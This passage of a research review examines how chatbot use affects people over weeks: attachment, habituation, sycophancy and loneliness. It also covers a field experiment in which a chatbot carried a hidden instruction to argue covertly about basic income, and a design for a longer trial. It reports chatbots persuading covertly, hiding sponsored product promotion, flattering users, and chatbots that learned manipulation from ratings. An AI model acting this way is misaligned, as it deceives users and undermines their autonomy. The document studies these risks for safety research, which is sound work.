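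But the two trials differ in more than the number of sessions. People in the main trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the other trial had gone a month without the chatbot. Their one conversation may have had an effect that faded by then. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, five minutes of emotional support from an AI made people more willing to choose an AI again when researchers asked immediately afterwards, even if they had wanted a human and got the AI by chance.

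Goodbyes allow a fairer comparison because both trials gave people the chance to say goodbye right after the last conversation. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one session, and the dose affected them only after a month. But people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Growing attachment without sensitisation

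Attachment could grow over a month even without sensitisation, if each session were equally strong and part of its effect carried over to the next. The formula for weekly sessions gives a rough idea of how much carries over.

Participants who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, for example by acting on its advice or wishing they could consult it between sessions. The gap was 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. If each week had added another 7.2 points and none of it had faded, the gap would have reached 28.8. Treating each week as one exposure of constant force, the actual figures imply that only about 29% of the effect carried over from one week to the next:

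7.2 × (1 + 0.29 + 0.29² + 0.29³) ≈ 10.1

For comfort with sharing personal information, the gap grew from 4.2 points to 9.3, which implies that about 62% carried over. These are rough estimates, since ratings may not add up as the formula assumes. The same figures also fit a person who forgets nothing but responds less each week. Both gaps grew much more slowly than they would have if the weekly effects had added up, so neither gives any reason to assume sensitisation.

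The main trial had no period without the chatbot, so it can't distinguish forgetting from habituation. It also can't show whether the attachment lasted or whether a warm chatbot would have regained its appeal after a break.

### Opposite trends in feeling understood

Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them and was connected to them grew in a trial of sycophantic advice but fell by 1.7 points a week in the steering trial. It fell fastest with the warmest chatbots, although these still scored about 10 points higher on average.

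Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks. They asked for advice on situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot supported whatever they thought. The neutral one presented several points of view, and a second step removed any approving language from its replies.

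From the start, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one. Over the three weeks this feeling grew slightly, and faster than it did with the neutral chatbot, even though the chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions. Other ratings, including how people felt afterwards and how certain they were of their views, stayed level or fell slightly.

Warmth and sycophancy don't explain the contradiction, because steering Llama towards warmth also made it much more sycophantic. But the trials used different models and questions. In one, people answered after each piece of advice, and in the other, they looked back over the week. Someone might feel well understood each time they bring a new problem, yet less and less connected to a chatbot they have to talk to every weekday. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano,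 2025) describes two older trials that also had conflicting results. Croes and Antheunis (2021) found that people liked a social chatbot less over seven conversations in three weeks. Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that attachment to chatbots increased over five weeks, though dependence on them did not.

A simulator would therefore need a separate habituation rate for each outcome, and perhaps for each kind of conversation.

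### Turning to AI instead of people

Several trials tested whether people come to prefer an AI to other people. In a 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans for discussing personal issues, but only when the conversations were personal. In the steering trial, personal topics also raised interest in AI companionship, by 7.5 points compared with political topics, even as the personal conversations became less engaging.

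In the trial of sycophantic advice, participants still preferred to take their problems to close friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, so a short study would have estimated it fairly well. This suggests that some effects on what people want emerge without months of use.

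*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) covered a shorter period but tested personalisation, which companies are adding to their products. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with one of three chatbots. One had no information about them, one had summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, and people also found it more useful, told it more intimate things and became more willing to follow its advice. This happened with all three chatbots. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, to regret about sharing information, or to how many impossible suggestions people accepted.

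The exceptions depended on the kind of personalisation. The rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them. After the first session, people using either personalised version were less ready to take its advice than those using the unpersonalised one, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for a chatbot to act as if it knew them already. The questionnaire version later made up part of the difference. Over the five days, people using the memory version or the unpersonalised one became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those using the questionnaire version did not. Everyone used an AI and each day had its own topic, so we can't tell how much of any of these trends came from repetition.

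In the steering trial, too, the chatbot's memory had little effect on liking or wellbeing, though participants clearly noticed it. So in a simulation, improving the chatbot's memory may matter less than giving the simulated user a realistic memory.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

Despite the changes in attachment, the steering trial found no effect of warmth on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The plausible range for emotional health was only −0.05 to 0.05, so any effect was probably small. Warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

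A comparison between two chatbots can't detect effects they share, such as taking up time that people would have spent with friends. Guingrich and Graziano therefore compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. They assigned 183 people to use one or the other for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. With about 78 people per group, the trial had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so it can't rule out effects the size of those in the larger trials.

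*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier paper on loneliness and dependence from the same 28-day ChatGPT study. Participants were asked to talk for at least five minutes a day, by text or in one of two voices, about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The first analysis found small differences between these groups, such as slightly less loneliness with voice, but it adjusted for how long people talked. Because the type of chatbot affected how long they talked, this adjustment can create differences that the chatbot didn't cause. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who talked for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

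*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of social chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. Use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The study is observational and its analyses are exploratory, so it can't settle whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. A year of heavy use might do harm that four weeks of short conversations do not, or lonely people might use chatbots more.

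In a randomised comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7. But they spent as much time with others, felt just as understood by them and were no less intellectually humble. The sycophantic chatbot may therefore have raised the standard by which people judged their friends without making them withdraw from those friends, though the satisfaction measure was exploratory and the effect was small.

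The table sorts the main outcomes by what happened as people kept using the chatbots.

| Pattern | Outcome | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | Warm chatbot's lead in engagingness | 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions | Kirk and colleagues |
| Fades | Feeling understood by the chatbot | Down 1.7 points a week | Kirk and colleagues |
| Fades | Wish for company, compared with word games | 0.49 points higher on day 7, no significant difference on day 21 | Guingrich and Graziano |
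| Grows | Sadness when the week's conversations end | Up 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week | Kirk and colleagues |
| Grows | Extra reliance with personal topics | 7.2 points to 10.1 over 4 weeks | Kirk and colleagues |
| Grows | Feeling understood by the chatbot | Small rise over 12 sessions | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Grows | Closeness to the chatbot | Up 0.15 points per session over 5 sessions | Akbulut and colleagues |
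| Appears early and stays | Sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people seek advice | 0.37 points | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Does not move | Helpfulness of the chatbot | No significant trend | Kirk and colleagues |
| Does not move | Emotional and social health | 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations | Kirk and colleagues |
| Does not move | Loneliness and social health, compared with word games | No significant difference | Guingrich and Graziano |
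| Does not move | Time spent with other people | −0.03 standard deviations | Ibrahim and colleagues |

### Paid participants and fixed chatbots

The trials paid people to continue, which helps in measuring habituation because participants who would otherwise have got bored and left stay in the data. But payment also removes one of the main signs of wanting, which is whether people choose to keep using the chatbot. In the ChatGPT study, people averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and this hardly changed over the four weeks. A few averaged much more, up to nearly 28 minutes.

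Guingrich and Graziano followed up with participants four weeks after the trial, when payments had stopped. Among those who answered, 22% of the chatbot group said they had used the chatbot again, compared with 62% for the word games. Six of 65 people were still using the chatbot, while 26 of 65 were still playing the word games. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that three weeks with a companion chatbot creates a strong habit in most people. It doesn't contradict the steering trial, which compared warm chatbots with cold ones rather than with word games, but it suggests caution about using people's stated intention to seek AI companionship to predict whether they will.

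Average results may also hide the people who matter most. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study that followed existing users, found that those who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to be using a chatbot later. Users' history with one chatbot may also carry over to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of it began to resemble their view of their own companion. A trial that recruits mostly newcomers can't show how such people respond, and neither can a simulated user who starts every episode with no history.

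Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reports, and people who answer the same questions about closeness or sadness every few days may pay more attention to those feelings. The goodbyes, the counts of personal disclosures and the use of the chatbot after the trial are closer to measures of behaviour, although participants reported their use after the trial themselves.

None of the trials trained a chatbot on what its users did weeks later. The researchers set the warmth, sycophancy or personalisation in advance and kept it fixed, apart from what some chatbots remembered. The trials can show what a given behaviour does to people over a month, but not whether an AI system would learn that behaviour from long-term rewards. A chatbot whose training rewarded return visits could adjust its warmth from week to week, for example by becoming more reserved when a user seemed to be tiring of it. The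 habituation in these trials might overstate how quickly such a chatbot's appeal would fade.

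## An eight-week field experiment in ordinary use

In most of the four-week trials, researchers chose what people talked about. People who use a chatbot on their own terms may rarely bring up the subject on which it could influence them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, pointed out that chatbots outdo expert human persuaders in experiments, but that there is no evidence of this outside them. When Hackenburg and colleagues paid people in 2025 to discuss politics with an AI, participants averaged seven turns, although only two were required for payment. So people will continue such a conversation once they are in it, but that doesn't show how often they would start one.

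A week after Tadepalli's essay, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported a field experiment that measured this.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The team built a chatbot service with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot and earned money for small tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in the service rose slightly. The team then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

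- The covert group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The control group (1,106 people) used an unmodified chatbot.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used an unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

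The chatbot's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences making its case, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening arose, it was to leave the subject alone. The team paid people in all three groups $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any topic.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy test. Few Americans have firm views on it, and everyday talk about work and money leads to it naturally. An AI company might also want to promote the policy as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

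In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income before and after a chat built into the survey. People in the single-conversation group received arguments against their view in this chat, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (plausible range zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert campaign, a shift that could easily be chance.

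Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks included one of the questions. The difference between the covert group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear growth. Each estimate has a margin of error of at least ±0.03, so these surveys rule out a rapid build-up but not a slow one.

The comparison favors the single conversation because people answered right after it, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. In the recontact studies of political persuasion, about 60% of the effect had faded after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, 0.14 standard deviations would remain, still about four times the covert effect.

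The service ran mainly on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Both models could persuade people. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### From 65 conversations to one argument

People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each during the eight weeks. In around 18 of these, a classifier flagged a message as a possible opening for the chatbot to raise basic income. The chatbot used about 11% of these openings, so it mentioned the subject in roughly two conversations per person, or 3.4% of the total. It clearly argued its assigned side in only about half of those. The average person therefore saw the argument 1.2 times in eight weeks, and 40% of the group never came across basic income in their conversations.

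The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks only a third had, so for all three groups the researchers added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and put suggested topics on its home page. Without these additions, reaching 60% of the covert group would have taken another 11 weeks.

While writing the instruction, the researchers ran a short test that replayed the opening messages of real conversations from the first four weeks. On 100 new messages, the chatbot raised basic income 30% of the time when told to support it and 23% when told to oppose it, about eight times the 3.4% rate in live use. The gap may partly reflect the paid tasks in those first weeks, which included researching economic data. A short test of propensity can therefore be far off, even with messages from real people, if the mix of subjects differs from ordinary use.

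This complicates Jacob Steinhardt's proposal to measure an AI system's behaviour in simulations and the effect of that behaviour in people. Combining the two measurements also requires knowing how often the behaviour has a chance to occur, which has to come from records of real use.

### Why rarity explains only part of the result

If the covert campaign failed only because so few people heard the argument, those who did hear it should have moved about as far as people in the single-conversation group. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Assuming that it had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people it reached is

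0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The figure is 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, with a plausible range from zero to 0.136.

One likely reason is that the mentions were so short. In covert conversations that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the open conversation got a sustained argument that answered their objections, rather than a passing remark in reply to a question about a household budget.

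Forgetting may be another reason. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and among them the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. If this difference isn't due to chance, the effect of a passing mention fades within days, which would also explain why the weekly surveys stayed flat. The team hadn't planned this analysis, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

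The covert effect was also no larger in the third of people predicted to give the chatbot the most openings than in the third predicted to give it the fewest. The researchers made these predictions by replaying each person's earlier conversations. The first group heard 1.87 persuasive arguments on average, and the second heard 0.78. This is only weak evidence that openings don't matter, because the experiment was too small to detect the expected difference. If every argument had the same small effect, the first group should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further.

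### Attitudes to social media over nine weeks

A side experiment during the first four weeks separates the effect of the chatbot's hidden instruction from the effect of having few openings to act on it. The team paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, so openings were no longer scarce. The hidden instruction told the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

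While the instructions were active, attitudes in the first group were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of its original size. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 in surveys five to eight weeks after the first measurement, and by nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Covert persuasion can evidently have an effect that lasts for some weeks when people devote a conversation to the subject.

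The first three weeks imply a weekly retention of about 0.84, close to the 0.81 that the recontact studies suggest for the first month. The later figures are too imprecise to show whether fading slowed after that. Velez and colleagues didn't preregister this side experiment. They compared the favourable instruction with a balanced one, so the figures don't show how a chatbot given either instruction differs from one given none.

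### Multiplying by the number of weeks

We can use these results to check whether multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of weeks gives a good estimate of the effect over eight weeks. Eight times 0.49 points is 3.9 points, enough to take someone from strongly opposing basic income to strongly supporting it. The table replaces the assumptions behind this estimate with the experiment's figures.

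| Assumptions | Predicted effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One open conversation a week, no fading | 2.9 |
| One open conversation a week, 16% fading per week | 1.7 |
| 1.2 open conversations in total, no fading | 0.43 |
| 1.2 mentions, each a quarter as strong, no fading | 0.11 |
| 1.2 mentions, each a quarter as strong, spread over eight weeks with 16% fading per week | 0.06 |
| Measured effect | 0.034 |

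Accounting for forgetting alone barely improves the prediction: the second one is still 50 times too high. Most of the correction comes from accounting for how rarely and briefly the chatbot made its argument. The last prediction falls within the plausible range of the measured effect, so we don't need to assume that people got used to the message. The calculation is rough because it treats an argument's effect as proportional to its length and uses a rate of fading measured on a different topic.

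A simulated episode about basic income would normally start with a question to the user about basic income. It could reproduce the effect of the open conversation perfectly and still have the same problem as the first row of the table.

The single conversation was also misleading about who would be influenced. It moved supporters of basic income more than opponents, by 0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22. In the covert group, opponents moved more than supporters, by 0.057 compared with 0.022. The covert difference may be chance, but there is a plausible explanation in the conversations. Arguments for basic income were easier for the chatbot to work in than arguments against it, and the chatbot often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. People being steered towards basic income therefore heard more about the policy and heard a stronger case.

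### Where openings are more common

Basic income was a favourable choice of subject because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Politics is similarly rare on commercial services. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026, found that 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, broadly defined. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

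But these openings cluster in time. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Primaries have a smaller effect, and *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* estimates that holding one raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. Because influence fades, a conversation the day before a vote matters more than one two months earlier, so an average over eight ordinary weeks could understate the risk around an election. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where many voters presumably have no firm opinion.

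When customers ask for a recommendation, they give a shopping assistant a chance to influence them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When people used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books, and 40.7% with a chatbot instructed to promote them and hide the promotion. Only about 15% of people in the last group reported noticing any bias. A shopping assistant that secretly favours some products could therefore influence customers in nearly every conversation.

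A chatbot can be warm or flattering in any reply, whatever the subject. We can therefore infer little from the basic-income result about the growing attachment in the four-week trials, where people experienced the chatbot's manner in every session.

### Users who notice can leave

A company could create more chances to influence users by having its chatbot raise a subject unprompted. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which made the manipulation easy to spot. The instruction in the field experiment was more restrained, but people in the covert group still rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on bias. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing both to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend.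 These differences were only just statistically significant.

Their actual use did not detectably fall. People in the covert group sent about 4 fewer messages each over the eight weeks, with a plausible range of 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. But the weekly payment gave everyone a reason to stay, so the experiment could not show how many dissatisfied users would have left an ordinary service.

Another experiment supports the idea that noticing bias weakens influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. The strongest version of this warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% and made people less willing to have such a conversation again.

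An episode with a fixed number of turns leaves this feedback out. If heavy-handed persuasion makes an extra 5% of users leave each week, about a third are gone after eight weeks, and the chatbot can no longer influence them or earn money from them. In a simulation where every user stays to the last turn, training doesn't penalize the chatbot for persuasion that would drive real users away, so it may learn to be pushier than would be profitable for a company with real customers.

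However, people's ability to stop using a chatbot limits only the kinds of influence they dislike. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a chatbot again if it had been sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

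Records of real use suggest the same thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common in personal areas such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A simulation in which users can leave would therefore need to model accurately why they leave, or it could penalise harmless bluntness and reward flattery.

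### What could make the effect larger or smaller

Several features of the field experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Attitudes to basic income are unusually easy to move, and politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive subject. The payments also kept people talking, and the news stories and suggested topics pushed some conversations towards the economy.

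Other features of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. The chatbot could raise the subject only once per conversation, and a second program removed closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. The team changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, although such training can make a model considerably more effective. People had also known the service for only four weeks, and the consent form had told them that they might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once would have far more chances to influence people, but outside auditors would also have more chances to notice.

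The team had planned a second survey four weeks after the first to measure how long the effects lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, and therefore did not measure how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

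## Study designs that could measure horizon-dependent influence

No published trial seems to have given people an assistant trained on how its users felt weeks later. Such a trial has to vary the optimisation horizon, the exposure period and the follow-up interval separately. Suppose researchers compared an assistant trained on immediate ratings and used for a week with one trained on later ratings and used for three months. If the second group changed more, either the training or the longer use could be responsible.

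### A trial that varies all three

Researchers could make two copies of one language model. In a preliminary study, several thousand volunteers talk to the original model and rate each conversation as soon as it ends. They rate it again four weeks later, when they know whether they took the advice and how it turned out. The researchers train one copy on the immediate ratings and the other on the delayed ratings, using the same conversations and method. The original model serves as a neutral assistant.

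Training the second copy on a prediction of the delayed rating would be quicker, but an assistant can learn to exploit a prediction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, one of whom described this problem. A company might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would become a poor predictor of activity on day 60.

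The researchers should also test with new volunteers whether the second copy earns better delayed ratings than the first. Williams and colleagues found that training became unstable at longer horizons, and if training fails here, the trial would compare two nearly identical copies. Even if training works, the second copy's horizon is only four weeks, so the trial can't rule out slower forms of influence.

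The main trial lasts 26 weeks. The researchers randomly assign people to one of eight groups. Six groups use a trained assistant, one for each combination of the two assistants and three exposure periods. Another group uses the neutral assistant, and the last uses no AI.

| Group | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–11 | Week 12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks of exposure | Trained | Trained | Trained | Neutral |
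| 4 weeks of exposure | Neutral | Trained | Trained | Neutral |
| 1 week of exposure | Neutral | Neutral | Trained | Neutral |
| Neutral throughout | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| No AI | None | None | None | None |

Everyone answers the same questions several times before the trial, weekly during it, and once more in week 26. The shorter exposures come at the end of the trial so that, by week 12, all the groups with an assistant have used one for the same total time, lived through the same news and answered the same number of surveys. These groups then differ only in which assistants they used and how long they used each one.

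### What each comparison measures

| Quantity | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Effect of the horizon | People with the delayed-rating and immediate-rating assistants, after the same exposure and on the same date |
| Whether that effect builds up | The size of that difference after 12 weeks and after 1 week |
| Habituation or sensitisation | The change during one session in week 12, for people in their first week and their twelfth week with the same assistant |
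| Decay | The gap between a 12-week group and the neutral group in weeks 12, 16 and 26 |
| Effect of using an AI at all | The neutral group and the no-AI group |

Google has used similar comparisons to study how people get used to search adverts. Hohnhold and colleagues compared users who had seen a new arrangement of adverts for months with users who saw it for a single day and otherwise saw the old one. Both groups saw the same thing on that day, so any difference in their behaviour came from what they had seen before. Here, the one-week group corresponds to the single-day users. If a session in week 12 moves newcomers by 1 point and long-term users by 0.3 points, earlier use has reduced the session's effect by 70%.

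Researchers could hold another session in week 12, on a subject the assistant hasn't raised before, to tell whether people are tired of the assistant or have already adopted its view. If long-term users respond to the assistant as strongly as newcomers do, they aren't tired of it in general.

Hohnhold and colleagues also showed both groups the same adverts after the experiment ended, and counted any remaining difference as a lasting change in the users. Weeks 13 to 16 use the same approach to provide the period without exposure that separates decay from habituation, without requiring people to give up AI altogether. The researchers should calculate decay separately for each trained assistant, because one trained on delayed ratings may have learned to produce lasting changes.

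An effect of the horizon could arise because the two assistants behave differently from the first day, or because they respond differently to people who have changed. To find out which, the researchers could give both assistants the same messages from week 1 and week 12, along with the preceding conversations, and compare the replies. This follows Jacob Steinhardt's proposal to measure an assistant's behaviour separately from its effects, but uses real users' messages instead of simulated ones.

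### Is 12 weeks long enough?

According to Sigerson and colleagues, changes to what a social media platform shows people can take about a month to have half their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If a chatbot's influence built up at that pace, along a smooth curve, people would show 15% of the eventual effect after one week, 47% after four and 85% after 12. The three exposure periods would then cover most of the build-up. But when the music service Pandora varied the number of adverts in an experiment, some effects more than doubled between two months and one year.

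Companies' experience also suggests that such a long trial may be unnecessary. Netflix researchers looked back at 200 experiments and found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Most of the workshop's experts weren't very worried about effects that change direction.

These results concern outcomes such as how much people use a service, and the size of an effect can change a lot even when its direction doesn't. Some of the exceptions are also much like the clickbait example. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than people who still had the old ranking. Facebook removed some of its protections against low-quality content for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. An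 assistant trained on delayed ratings could similarly get worse ratings in the first week and better ones by the twelfth.

A cheaper approach is to predict the long-term effect from short-term measurements. The experts agreed that a company must run at least some long experiments to check such predictions, and that predictions tend to work only for experiments of the same type. Nobody has yet run the long experiments that would show which early measurements predict a chatbot's influence after three months.

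### How many people the trial needs

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the smallest effect that meets this standard is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The field experiment on basic income by Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people and a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people, or 10,264, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If the true effect is the 0.034 they measured, an identical experiment would detect it only about half the time.

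The experiment was already unusually precise because participants had answered questions about basic income up to six times before it began. Comparing two groups of that size without any earlier information would give a standard error of about 0.04. Adjusting for earlier answers and other characteristics therefore improved precision almost as much as recruiting five times as many people would have. The gain will be smaller for outcomes that vary more from week to week, such as loneliness, and for surveys taken long after the first answers.

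With the same precision, each comparison between two groups in the crossed design needs about 1,283 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05, or 10,264 people across all eight groups. Velez and colleagues got answers to their final survey from 81% of participants, and at that rate the trial would have to start with about 12,700. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters to find their 3,160 participants. Recruiting 12,700 the same way would take about 20 million invitations, but the voter files of their three states contained only 13.1 million people with an email address.

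Testing whether the horizon matters more after 12 weeks than after one is even harder, because it compares two differences. Chance errors from four groups enter the result, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.05 to 0.07. Those groups would have to double in size to bring it back to 0.05. The effect of the horizon averaged over all three exposure periods is easier to detect, with a smallest detectable effect of about 0.03.

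A team with less money could drop the four-week groups and the no-AI group, which leaves five groups and about 6,400 people at the end. It could still estimate habituation, decay and the effect of the horizon, but would learn less about how quickly influence builds up.

### Keeping the comparison fair for six months

Attrition is most harmful when it differs between groups. In the basic-income experiment, the response rates of the three groups differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, but the groups used nearly identical chatbots. If one of the trained assistants is tiresome, more people will abandon it. The researchers should keep surveying and paying people who stop using their assistant, and analyse all participants according to the group they were assigned to. Leaving out the people who quit would make a tiresome assistant look more popular and more influential than it is.

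Taking part in a study can also change people. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may talk differently to a chatbot when they know researchers are recording the conversation. To check whether weekly surveys have an effect, researchers could survey a random fifth of each group only at the start, in week 12 and in week 26, then compare their final answers with those of the people surveyed every week.

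The assistants must stay the same throughout. Sigerson and colleagues describe long experiments in which a company keeps improving the product, so the final result reflects a series of changes. The researchers can avoid this by using saved copies of their models. If they have to fix a fault, they should fix it in every group on the same day. But an identical change can affect the groups differently. In the basic-income experiment, for example, everyone received the economics stories, but the stories gave only the covert chatbot more chances to argue its case.

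A saved copy also becomes outdated, and by the third month people may prefer newer chatbots from other companies and do much of their talking there. If half of each person's conversations happen elsewhere and influence is proportional to use, the effect falls by half, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. One way to deal with this is to block other chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people install a browser extension that blocked AI websites, and recorded a violation if someone sent ChatGPT a message anyway. A less restrictive version could count visits to other chatbots without blocking them.

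The no-AI group makes recruitment especially difficult. Participants in that study agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which comes to $480 each over 12 weeks. People who depend heavily on a chatbot are presumably the least likely to accept. If everyone in the crossed trial had to agree in advance to join any group, researchers would lose the people they most want to study. They may do better to run the comparison with no AI as a separate trial.

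The researchers also need measures besides self-report. After the survey in week 26, they could let everyone choose one of the three assistants to keep, without payment, and count how often people return to it. They could also let people choose between discussing a problem with an AI or a person. Software can estimate someone's mood or beliefs from their conversations, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may have a problem without ever mentioning it. This method also misses people who have stopped talking to the assistant.

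### Ethical limits

Researchers can't ethically give people a deliberately manipulative assistant for months. The crossed design doesn't instruct any assistant to manipulate, but chatbots trained on simulated users learned to manipulate from immediate ratings alone, so researchers would have to test both assistants thoroughly before the trial, exclude people in crisis and stop if harm appeared. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them immediately to unsafe conversations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask participants for consent again as a study goes on. Someone who has grown attached to an assistant by week 10 may see the risks differently than in week 1.

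These safeguards also limit what the trial can show. If the researchers filter out every reply that encourages dependence, they can't measure how much dependence the unfiltered assistant would have caused. The results would apply to assistants that had passed similar tests.

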